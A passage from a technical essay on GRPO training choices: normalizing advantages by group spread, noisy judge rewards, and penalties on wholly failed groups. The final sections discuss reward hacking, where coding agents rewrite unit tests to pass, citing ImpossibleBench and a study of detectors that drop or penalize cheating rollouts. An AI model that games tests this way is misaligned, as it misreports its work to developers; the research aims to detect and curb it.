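Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons, usually by four to seven points. The exception, a drop of 0.9 points, is well within the margin of error. On math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as expected if its harm comes from amplifying judge error, because an exact check has no such error.

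The experiment is good evidence against dividing by σ when a reward model assigns the scores, but it doesn't show that near-tied groups were the cause. Leaving out the division changes the weight of every group, and nobody measured how much of the score spread in near-tied groups was error. GPT-4o may also share some of the reward model's biases.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a different graded reward, which combined a judge's verdicts on a list of criteria, its overall rating, and the results of programs that check exact requirements such as word counts. Their version without division multiplies the distance from the mean by 6, which keeps the updates at roughly the usual size. This is equivalent to dividing by a spread of about 0.17 for every group, so groups with a smaller spread have less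 influence than they would if divided by their own spread, and groups with a larger spread have more.

The two versions improved at the same pace at first. Later the one without division improved faster and reached a higher peak, in both training reward and a test of instruction following. Weng and colleagues describe this as a diagnostic run with a weaker judge than in their main experiments. The run supports the earlier result but adds little information about the size of the effect.

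A study of recommenders points the other way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* compared ordinary group scaling with *batch scaling*, which divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch. Batch scaling keeps the overall size of the updates steady but lets near-tied groups count for less. The model wrote lists of 20 titles in answer to requests on Reddit, and the test measured what percentage of the titles that people had actually suggested appeared in its list. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter model:

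| A title earns | Group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly chosen responder named it | 20.97 | 20.43 |
| The share of responders who named it | 22.53 | 21.95 |
| 1 if any responder named it | 22.53 | 21.84 |

Group scaling was ahead by 0.5 to 0.7 points each time. In the first row, the random choice of responder accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Larger models showed no clear difference for the reward in the last row.

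However, two of these rewards can't produce near-ties. With eight lists and a reward of 0 or 1 for each position, the spread is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so group scaling magnifies one group at most about 1.5 times as much as another. Only the reward in the middle row allows very small differences, and group scaling did better there too. The same combination was less safe on Llama-3.2-3B, where, without a control on list length, the model's drift from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps.

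The study also varied the noise by averaging the reward over one, two, four or all responders. Under batch scaling, validation accuracy was 1.4 points higher with the cleanest reward than with the noisiest, but this trend disappeared under group scaling. So noise in the reward can lower accuracy, but removing the division isn't always the best way to reduce that effect.

### When division turned a tiny reward into the main one

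In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model as an agent on ALFWorld's household tasks. It earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also earned a reward for predicting what it would observe next, based on how much its prediction accuracy changed from one step to the next. This reward could add at most 0.1 points over a whole run.

The prediction reward was small next to a reward of 10, but when all four runs in a group failed, only it and an equally small penalty for invalid actions could make their rewards differ. Because the division cancels the scale of the rewards, making the prediction reward smaller doesn't weaken its effect in such a group, as long as the penalty is negligible.

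Wang tried multiplying the prediction reward by 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and training collapsed each time. The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Advantages in failed groups reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation. They could get that large because the training code compared up to 200 steps at once rather than four runs.

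| Training method | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Task reward only, with division | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added, with division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward added, without division | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward added, with division, failed groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random reward of equal variance added, with division | 23.4% |
| Task reward only, without division | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from one training run each, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the collapse and the recovery are far too large to be chance. The division also seemed to lower scores when there was no prediction reward. In a separate evaluation on 140 games, the model trained on task reward alone scored 57.9% without the division, while three runs with it averaged 44.1%.

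A fixed rule, not a judge, checked the predictions in this experiment, so the small reward differences were accurate. But they measured something that had little to do with finishing the task, and repeated scoring would not have revealed that problem. A small difference should therefore get a full-sized update only if it is reliable and tracks what the developer wants.

The experiment also compares down-weighting with a gate that drops every failed group. The gate prevented the collapse but left the success rate 12 points below that of the version without division. It removed 23% to 77% of the samples in each step, and the division could still amplify small differences in the remaining groups.

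### Whether finer scores help

If small differences were only noise, a judge that produces more ties should do no harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested several ways of asking a judge for scores. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per question. The judge, either a 3-billion-parameter model or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met.

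Zhang and colleagues compared having a judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each one from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge but only three of eight with the weaker one, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. When checked against a panel of larger models, the stronger judge's ratings were also slightly less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested.

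This suggests that a capable judge's finer distinctions can be useful even when its individual scores are no more accurate. A rating can distinguish an answer that half meets a criterion from one that barely does, even though both would get the same true-or-false verdict. The final test may have favored the stronger judge because it used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as that judge.

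In other comparisons, the number of ties was a poor predictor of results. The weaker judge produced fewer ties when it wrote its critique before its verdict. In the smaller model's medical training, 36.3% of pairs tied with the critique first and 43.7% with the verdict first. Yet training with the verdict-first judge led to higher scores on both medical tests, 0.153 versus 0.140 and 0.275 versus 0.266. The extra distinctions apparently didn't help, perhaps because mistaken critiques misled the judge.

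The clearest case involved the stronger judge and Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions. When the judge gave only verdicts, 69.4% of pairs tied, compared with 34.8% when it wrote critiques first. The share of groups lost to training because all eight responses tied rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. Test scores hardly changed, going from 0.261 to 0.262 and from 0.321 to 0.323.

When the weaker judge assessed all criteria in a single call, however, the share of fully tied groups in Qwen3-1.7B's science training rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and scores on the two science tests fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494. Judging all criteria at once also made this judge less accurate, so ties may not explain the lower scores. Together, these comparisons don't support a general rule that near-ties are noise or that they are signal.

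### Whether the directions are arbitrary

Judge errors that are independent from one response to the next push the model in different directions, so they mostly cancel over many groups. After N groups, the useful part of the total update has grown in proportion to N, while the random part has grown only in proportion to √N. In the near-tied example, the useful push from one group is 0.4 times as large as the random one. After 100 such groups, it is four times as large, provided the same qualities make responses better on all the prompts. The remaining noise moves the model in a random walk, which wastes training and can erode skills but favors no particular direction.

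Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze this for pass-or-fail checkers that make mistakes. Their theory depends on one number:

J = (chance that a right answer passes) − (chance that a wrong answer passes)

The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where J is the checker's pass rate on right answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, right answers gain probability and noise only slows learning. If J is zero, the theory predicts no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers gain probability. Suppose a checker passes 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3. When half the model's answers are right, the gap is 0.60 instead of the 2 that a perfect checker would give, so the model learns at about 30% of the speed. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B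 on Python problems with artificially corrupted verdicts and found that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

By this account, "arbitrary directions" overstates the effect of independent error. A judge that is right slightly more often than wrong still moves the model the right way on average. But slow learning can hurt performance. In Wang's experiment, a random reward gave the agent no direction to follow, yet success fell from 49.5% to 23.4%, compared with zero under the prediction reward.

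Even random rewards can have a consistent effect. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned regardless of its answers, and the model still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing. The paper attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. On balance, clipping favored habits the model already had, such as working through problems in code.

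*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the gains from random rewards may reflect memorized answers. Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems when given only part of the text, which suggests that it had been trained on them. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The gains from random rewards are therefore not good evidence that judge noise is harmless in general.

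A steady bias is more dangerous than independent error because it never cancels out. If a judge slightly prefers long answers, every group pushes the model toward length, and this push grows in proportion to N, as does the push toward better answers. The bias matters most in near-tied groups, where quality differences are too small to outweigh it.

Suppose the judge from the earlier example adds 0.03 to the score for each standard deviation of additional length, and length has nothing to do with quality. In the near-tied group, one standard deviation of quality is worth only 0.02, so the judge rewards length more than quality. In the wide group, quality counts ten times as much as length. If training contains equal numbers of both groups, the total push toward length compares with the push toward quality as follows:

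| Method | Push toward length, relative to quality |
|---|---|
| Divide by σ | 45% |
| Subtract the mean only | 19% |
| Drop near-tied groups | 10% |

The best argument for a gate is that dividing by σ gives the judge's biases the most influence where its scores carry the least information about quality. This problem has little to do with random noise. The gate can't remove the bias from groups with a wide spread of rewards, so the remaining 10% persists however long training lasts.

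The checker theory has a similar limitation because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of passing, whereas a real checker may reliably accept one particular trick. Such a trick can spread even if the checker catches most other mistakes. As it spreads, the overall chance that a wrong answer passes rises and J falls.

### Shrinking the update instead of skipping it

Subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation is a gentler alternative to a gate. The typical advantage is then 0.054 in the near-tied example and 0.304 in the wide group, so the near-tied group has about a sixth of the influence. Unlike the filter in *UniWorld-V2*, this method needs no threshold, so a group just above a cutoff doesn't suddenly count in full. CoRPO also leaves out the division and gets the same benefit.

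Subtracting the mean still gives a near-tied group more influence than it deserves, because judge error alone keeps its scores apart. A developer who knows the size of the error could go further. The best linear estimate of how far a response's quality lies from the group's average is

(r_i − μ) × Var f / (Var f + τ²)

In the near-tied group, this multiplies each distance from the mean by 0.14, which reduces the typical advantage to 0.007. In the wide group, it multiplies each distance by 0.97, which reduces the typical advantage to 0.296. The wide group then has 40 times the influence of the near-tied one, instead of about six times. The effect is close to that of a gate, but it keeps whatever information the scores contain.

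Down-weighting is less effective when nearly every group is near-tied. Batch scaling divides by the spread of the whole batch, so when that spread is small, it scales small differences back up to full size. AdamW has a similar effect over longer periods because it adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. A developer training on prompts where every answer is about equally bad will therefore get much less protection from down-weighting than these figures suggest, and would need a gate to keep the small differences out reliably.

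Capping the influence of a small reward isn't enough. Wang also tried scaling the prediction reward separately and limiting its share of the advantage. Its contribution in failed groups was then about 0.07, smaller than the 0.1 it had in the harmless version without division, but the success rate was still only 31.2%. The cap limited the reward's contribution, but the division still gave a trivial difference in prediction accuracy as much weight as a large one.

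### Telling information from error

Small reward differences are most likely to be informative when they come from an exact test. If one program passes 52 of 100 unit tests and another passes 50, the gap of 0.02 is real, although it may be weak evidence of which program is closer to a correct solution. When a judge assigns the rewards, a developer has to measure the judge's error before treating a gap that small as real.

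The simplest way to check whether a small reward difference is judge noise is to score the same responses several times. Weng and colleagues did this for 100 prompts, with 16 responses each and ten rounds of scoring. A response's advantage changed sign between rounds 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that check exact requirements reduced this to 11.8%. They chose prompts on which the responses differed in how many requirements they met, so advantages would probably change sign more often in groups of nearly equal responses.

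Averaging k scorings of each response also reduces the variance of independent error from τ² to τ²/k. In the near-tied example, four scorings raise the correlation between advantage and quality from 0.37 to 0.62, and 16 raise it to 0.85. A developer can estimate τ² from the disagreement between scorings, then subtract τ²/k from the variance of the averaged scores to estimate Var f. A single group of eight is too small for a precise estimate, so the developer would have to pool many groups with similar spreads.

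Scoring the same text repeatedly can still miss most of a judge's error. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups and produced 55 versions of each, changing the wording, order or format but not the plan itself. Three judges scored every version, and also scored the original five times. Gemini-3-Flash gave each original the same score all five times, so its error appeared to be zero. Across the 55 versions, the variance of its scores reached 1.72, a typical error of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. If some phrasings reliably score higher, the model in training can learn to use them.

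Judge error also varied with plan quality. For plans involving eight people, the average variance across versions was 1.10 for good and middling plans but only 0.25 for poor ones, whose scores clustered near the bottom of the scale. A developer who measured the judge's error on good responses would overestimate its error on bad ones and might skip groups with real differences. With Gemini-3-Flash, fixed scoring criteria roughly halved the variance for good and middling plans, from 1.57 to 0.82.

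A developer can test whether a difference is relevant as well as reliable by checking it against a separate outcome. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model uses to solve a problem. They multiply the reasoning's quality score by how much it raises the second model's success rate, so a polished explanation that doesn't help adds nothing to that part of the reward. This improved average coding accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points across three models, compared with rewarding success alone. The method takes more compute because the second model must attempt each problem several times with and without the reasoning.

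None of these experiments settles the question, because none changed only the near-tied groups. A direct test could train the same model three times, changing only whether those groups keep the judge's scores, have their scores shuffled among the responses within each group, or are dropped. Shuffling keeps the advantages the same size but removes any connection to the responses. If the real scores beat both alternatives, small differences are worth learning from. If dropping the groups beats shuffling, random error alone harms training. If the real scores do worse than the shuffled ones, the judge has a consistent bias, which scoring the responses more often would not fix.

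## Whether wholly failed groups can teach anything

When an exact check rejects every response in a group, the verdicts are reliable but identical, and researchers disagree about whether a model can learn from them. In one experiment, dropping these groups was the most helpful change to training. In another, a model improved by training only on its own wrong answers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model learns much more from a penalty on a prompt it sometimes solves than on one it almost never solves.

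### The ablation behind Reinforce-Rej

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, wanted to know why GRPO does better than REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method. Their version of REINFORCE used the reward itself as the advantage, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It therefore penalizes every response in an all-wrong group, whereas GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. They sampled four responses per problem and tried several changes to REINFORCE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

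| Change to REINFORCE | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Remove all-wrong groups | Largest gain in reward |
| Remove all-right groups | Little help |
| Remove both | Slightly better reward, steadier entropy |
| Remove both and divide by the standard deviation | Little further gain |
| Subtract the group's mean reward | No gain in reward, more drift from the starting model |

Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO does better mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups. Their Reinforce-Rej method, which removes both all-wrong and all-correct groups, reached about the same accuracy as GRPO.

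Their main comparison measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. It included RAFT++, which trains only on right answers.

| Model | Before training | REINFORCE | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 52.9 | 52.5 | 53.9 |

GRPO beat REINFORCE by 6.0 points on Llama but only 1.0 on Qwen. REINFORCE still raised both models far above their starting scores, so training on failed groups did not prevent learning.

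The last row of the ablation is a problem for the explanation. If all four rewards are −1, their mean is also −1, so subtracting it leaves four zeros. *Beyond Variance* (2026) shows that this happens whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Subtracting the mean therefore removes the learning signal from all-wrong groups, just as GRPO does, yet it brought no improvement.

Subtracting the mean also gives nearly the same advantages as GRPO in the other groups. With one right answer in four, it gives +1.5 and −0.5, while GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58. With two right answers, both give +1 and −1. A difference of at most 15% is unlikely to explain why one method worked and the other didn't. Some other setting, such as the drift penalty, may have differed, or the results may have varied by chance between runs. Removing groups, unlike zeroing them, can also give the remaining ones more weight. The ablation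 is good evidence that removing all-wrong groups helped this model, but it only weakly supports the claim that this is why GRPO beats REINFORCE.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems with only wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't show that the failed groups caused the worse performance, since a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

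### Training on nothing but wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split REINFORCE into two halves. One version of training reinforced right answers and ignored wrong ones, and the other penalized wrong answers and ignored right ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@8 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
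|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

The model's pass@1 on MATH rose 12.5 points, nearly as much as with GRPO, even though training never reinforced a right answer. The model also kept the variety in its answers that lets many attempts solve more problems than a single attempt. Training only on right answers removed much of that variety.

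Zhu and colleagues explain the gains by the effect of a penalty on a single token. Most of the probability the token loses goes to continuations that were already likely, as happens with whole responses. If the token's probability was already close to 1, the penalty barely changes it, which protects ordinary grammar and notation. The penalty stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. They conclude that this training refines the model's existing knowledge and doesn't add new behavior.

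That account works only if some of the likely alternatives are good, which is more plausible on a problem the model often solves, so the gains could come mostly from mixed groups. Failed groups did affect training, because the researchers switched off a normalization step that would have turned the −1 rewards into zeros. But they did not measure the effects of the two kinds of group separately.

The untrained model got 36.8% of single attempts on MATH wrong, and it failed all eight attempts on 11.6% of problems. If the training problems were about as hard as the test problems, roughly a third of the wrong answers (11.6 out of 36.8) would have been in wholly failed groups at the start of training, with groups of eight. The rest would have been in groups that also contained a right answer.

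Later studies found less consistent gains. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on wrong answers alone raised the reward, but less than training on both kinds of answer. Training on wrong answers alone damaged the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned reasoning from a stronger model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without rising steadily, and the model eventually produced garbled text. Training only on right answers also failed on the distilled model, and it taught Qwen3-8B-Base to guess answers without reasoning.

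*EAPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. Training on bad answers alone gave the best scores for relevance and for overlap with reference answers. But on one dataset, a language-model judge scored the resulting model's answers at 0.544, compared with 0.783 after training on good answers alone.

Long runs also seem to need some positive reinforcement alongside penalties. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of steps of only penalizing wrong answers, but not when they also reinforced right answers at a tenth of the usual weight.

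### What a uniform penalty does on average

None of these papers gives the following calculation, but it needs only one standard fact. If the model samples responses from its current probabilities, the directions that would make each response more likely average to zero:

E[∇ log π(y | x)] = 0

This is because the probabilities always add up to one, so the model cannot make every response more likely at once. Let p be the success rate, d₊ the average direction for successful responses and d₋ the average direction for failures. Then

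p d₊ + (1 − p) d₋ = 0

−d₋ = (p / (1 − p)) d₊

Penalizing a failure moves the model along −d₋. On average, this is the same direction as reinforcing a success, but the push is p/(1 − p) times as strong. This also holds for wholly failed groups, because each response in such a group is a random failure. The model can therefore learn something about success from a group that contains no successes.

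In the four-answer example from the case for penalties, the group was unlucky and the correct answer gained no probability. Averaged over every possible failed pair, the correct answer's probability rises from 5.00% to 5.06%.

When success is rare, the average failure pushes the model only slightly in the right direction, while the sampling noise stays about the same size. Averaging n failures reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If p is the probability of success and failures vary about as much as successes, it takes ((1 − p)/p)² failures to indicate the right direction as clearly as one success.

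| Success rate | Push per failure, relative to a success | Failures needed to match one success | Groups of eight that fail entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 81 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 9,801 | 92% |
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough | 100% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model needs about 10,000 failures to learn what it could learn from one success, which it would find about once in every 100 attempts. If the success rate is zero, the failures provide only sampling noise. This fits the results on the graph task Prakash and Buvanesh studied, where the model never succeeded until they added easier problems.

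The same reasoning shows what happens if a developer adds a penalty of −1 for every failure in the groups that GRPO ignores. Bay and Yearick's formula gives the average push from mixed groups, and the noise depends only on the size of the advantages. With groups of eight:

| | 10% success rate | 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Additional push toward successes | 21% | 36% |
| Additional noise | 33% | 260% |
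| Best size of penalty | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Improvement in signal-to-noise ratio with that penalty | 3% | 0.5% |

At success rates of both 10% and 1%, a full-sized penalty adds more noise than useful signal. A much smaller penalty helps slightly at 10% and hardly at all at 1%. So the model can learn something from a uniform penalty on failed groups, but it learns least on the prompts where such groups are most common.

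### How well the calculation fits the experiments

The calculation can help explain why Zhu and colleagues saw gains and Xiong and colleagues saw harm. Zhu and colleagues' main model solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt, so most of its failures were on problems with a useful success rate. Xiong and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 14% on its benchmarks, and REINFORCE penalized its failures at full strength.

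The calculation also limits how much failed groups could have contributed to Zhu and colleagues' result. A group of eight fails with probability (1 − p)⁸, so failed groups supply p(1 − p)⁷ of the total push of p toward right answers. Averaged over problems, p(1 − p)⁷ is the gain in pass@k from adding an eighth attempt. The untrained model's score rose by 4.7 points between pass@4 and pass@8, and each additional attempt helps less than the one before, so the eighth added at most 1.2 points. Pass@1, which is the average of p, was 63.2, so failed groups supplied less than 2% of the push. Their share could reach 9% if the push from each success is stronger on harder problems, in proportion to 1 − p. Failed groups thus supplied less than a tenth of the average push, although they held about a third of the wrong answers at the start.

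Another prediction is only partly correct. Reinforcing only successes and penalizing only failures should have the same average effect, p d₊. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, pass@1 on MATH was similar, at 74.1 when training only on successes and 75.7 when training only on failures. But pass@256 was 91.2 with successes and 96.9 with failures, so the average effect doesn't explain how penalties preserve variety. Sampling noise or the details of the training algorithm must account for the difference.

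Those details matter because the calculation makes several assumptions:

- The model being updated is the one that wrote the responses.
- No clipping limits the updates.
- The loss adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens without dividing by its length.

Xiong and colleagues' training broke all three. They used each batch for more than one update, applied clipping and divided by length. Dividing by length has a predictable side effect. If L is the length of a response, then

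E[(1/L) ∇ log π(y | x)] = ∇ E[1/L]

so penalizing every response equally makes the average of 1/L smaller, which favors longer responses. Even at a success rate of zero, a uniform penalty can therefore teach the model to write more. Tang and colleagues did observe longer responses when they trained on wrong answers alone, although they attribute this to a lack of pressure to be brief.

### Penalizing failures only when something passes

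Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to testing failed groups directly. They studied checks that can reject a bad answer but can't certify a good one. A program that fails a public unit test is certainly wrong, for example, while one that passes may still contain a bug. Their method, NOPO, therefore penalizes responses that fail and never reinforces those that pass. It multiplies the penalties in each group by

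(c / G)^γ

where c is the number of responses that pass and G is the group size. If γ is zero, every group gets the full penalty. If γ is positive, wholly failed groups get none. Xu and colleagues argue that such a group gives no indication of where the lost probability should go.

They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the TACO benchmark, with 16 responses per problem. They then measured pass@16 on the training problems, using complete tests, and on three other programming benchmarks.

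| γ | Penalty on wholly failed groups | Training problems | Average of other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full | 17.82 | 38.53 |
| 0.5 | None | 19.30 | 39.55 |
| 1 | None | 19.52 | 41.44 |
| 2 | None | 18.73 | 39.55 |

All three versions that ignored failed groups did better than the one that penalized them. On Qwen3-8B, setting γ to 1 instead of 0 improved pass@16 on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

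However, the weight also reduces penalties in mixed groups. If one response in 16 passes, the penalty falls to a quarter of its full size when γ is 0.5 and to a sixteenth when γ is 1. Some of the gain may come from smaller penalties on hard prompts. A γ just above zero would remove the failed groups and leave the mixed ones almost unchanged, but Xu and colleagues did not test such a value.

The default of γ = 1 agrees well with the calculation. When success is rare, p/(1 − p) is close to p, so weighting each group by its pass rate gives failures influence roughly in proportion to the information they carry. This could explain why γ = 1 did better than the other values, though some of the programs that passed in this experiment were wrong.

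NOPO mostly improved what the model could solve with many attempts. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 rose from 25.0% before training to 26.9% with NOPO and 37.2% with GRPO. Its pass@512 rose from 51.1% to 67.0% with NOPO but fell to 48.5% with GRPO. A developer who cares about the first answer would still choose GRPO here.

### When failures differ

The calculation covers only penalties that treat all failures alike. A graded reward can also teach the model which failures are closer to success, if the grades track real progress. CoRPO's advantages combine the two kinds of information. For the failed group with rewards of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15 and a floor of 0.7, each advantage is the sum of a shared penalty and a ranking:

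| Reward | Shared penalty | Ranking | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.55 | −0.10 | −0.65 |
| 0.30 | −0.55 | +0.15 | −0.40 |
| 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| 0.15 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |

The shared penalty is about six times as large as a typical difference in the ranking. On a prompt with a very low success rate, the penalty adds mostly noise, which may obscure the useful signal from the ranking. But removing the penalty would reinforce the response that scored 0.30, and the floor is meant to prevent that. A smaller shared penalty would reduce the noise, but it would have to stay above 0.15 to avoid reinforcing that response.

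LENS and RL-ZVP also distinguish among failures, which may be why both gained from failed groups while the uniform version of RL-ZVP gained almost nothing.

### An experiment that could decide

None of these experiments changed only the penalty on wholly failed groups. To do that, researchers could sample each prompt several thousand times before training and sort the prompts by success rate, such as near 10%, near 1%, near 0.1% and zero. Every run would use ordinary GRPO on mixed groups, but the penalty for each response in a failed group would be 0, 0.03, 0.3 or 1, depending on the run. Failed groups with no penalty would still count in the batch average, because dropping them would make the other updates larger. The researchers would repeat this with groups of 4, 16 and 64 responses, using several random seeds, then measure success rates on the same prompts and on new ones.

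If the calculation is right, a penalty of 1 should do more harm at a success rate of 1% than at 10%, and a penalty of 0.3 should help slightly at 10%. Larger batches should reduce the harm, because more of the noise averages out. A uniform penalty of any size should not help directly on prompts where success is impossible.

A further run could give every response in a failed group +1 instead of −1. This would reverse the average push but keep the noise the same size. If rewards and penalties did equal damage on prompts with almost no successes, noise would be the likely cause. If penalties did clearly better, they would have some benefit that the calculation leaves out. They might make responses more varied and so help the model find solutions that did not appear in thousands of earlier samples.

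## Whether leaving bad samples out keeps bad behavior from being learned

A rollout can be unacceptable because of how it earned its reward, and in that case the reward can't be used to detect the problem. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Seven are honest but fail the unit tests, and the eighth rewrites the tests and passes. GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each honest attempt −0.38.

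The developer would accept none of the eight rollouts, so the whole group has failed. A tie filter still keeps the group because the rewards differ, and a reward floor doesn't help because the cheat's reward is above it. A gate on conduct needs a separate detector that looks for cheating regardless of reward. The developer then has to choose whether to drop the rollouts the detector flags or penalize them.

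### Tasks that only cheating can pass

Some tasks offer no honest way to earn a reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks with incorrect unit tests, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. The frontier models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. The benchmark evaluates trained models, but a developer could accidentally create similar training tasks by including a faulty test.

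A tie filter gives no protection on such a task. If all eight rollouts are honest, they all fail and the filter drops the group, but if some of them cheat, the group stays and GRPO reinforces the cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of its rollouts, about 92% of groups of eight would tie, and the other 8% would each push the model toward cheating. Plain GRPO learns from the same groups, but dynamic sampling also refills the batch after dropping ties, which gives those groups more weight. An honest agent would report that the tests are wrong. Rewarding that report, like the rewards for honest abstention, would give GRPO something acceptable to reinforce.

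### Dropping compared with penalizing

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies cheating that emerges during training. It builds on a smaller benchmark from December 2025.

In the 2025 benchmark, Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. Every problem had a correct solution, but a flaw in the scoring software let the model replace the tests with its own. Before training, the model tried this in about one response in a thousand. After training without a detector, it cheated successfully about 79% of the time.

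The researchers then added a detector and compared two ways of using it. One removed each flagged rollout from training. The other subtracted the reward for a correct solution from each flagged rollout, so a detected cheat got the same reward as an honest failure. They tried both with five detectors: a perfect one, two versions of it with random mistakes (90% and 70% accurate), a language-model judge, and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations).

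With the perfect detector, the final model cheated in 0.9% of its responses when flagged samples were dropped and in about 0% when they were penalized. Both models solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. With the probe, the model learned to cheat in one of the three dropping runs and in none of the penalty runs. With the judge, it learned to cheat in two of the three dropping runs, while penalties still gave some protection. Across all five detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four of the 15 dropping runs and one of the 15 penalty runs.

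This split weakly favors penalties, since one at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good. Dropping samples damaged coding ability less than penalizing them did. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3, p = 0.03).

The workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical conversation task that partly rewards the model for agreeing with the user. Its best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating.

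### Why cheating grew even when every cheat was dropped

Dropping flagged rollouts left some cheating even with a perfect detector, which is surprising because no successful cheat ever contributed to an update. The researchers attribute the remaining cheating to a related behavior that did contribute. The detector flagged a rollout only if it passed its own tests and failed the real ones, so a rollout that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in training with its full reward. Attempts to replace the tests became more common, and cheating slowly rose with them.

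A simple calculation shows why penalties might cope better with this. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time, whether or not it replaces the tests, and that replacing them always produces a pass, which earns 1 point. A habit tends to spread if the rollouts that have it earn more, on average, than those that don't. These are the average rewards of the rollouts that remain in training:

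| | Replaces the tests | Leaves the tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Flagged rollouts dropped | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Flagged rollouts penalized | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dropping removes the wrong programs that came with replaced tests but keeps the other wrong programs, so replacing the tests always accompanies success in the samples that remain. Training therefore still favors replacing the tests, though less strongly than without a detector, because four-fifths of those rollouts are gone. The penalty keeps the wrong programs in the comparison, which removes the advantage of replacing the tests. Dropping would also remove it if the detector flagged every attempt to replace the tests, including those that accompany a correct program. A detector should therefore look for any attempt to replace the tests, not only those that changed the verdict.

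Penalizing cheats has another benefit over dropping them when the detector misses some. A dropped cheat contributes nothing, so it can't offset the positive advantage that each missed cheat still gets. The next table shows the cheat's average advantage in two groups of eight, assuming a detector that catches nine cheats in ten and never flags honest work.

| Rule | Seven honest failures, one cheat | Five honest failures, two honest successes, one cheat |
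|---|---|---|
| No detector | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Drop the cheat if flagged | +0.26 | +0.13 |
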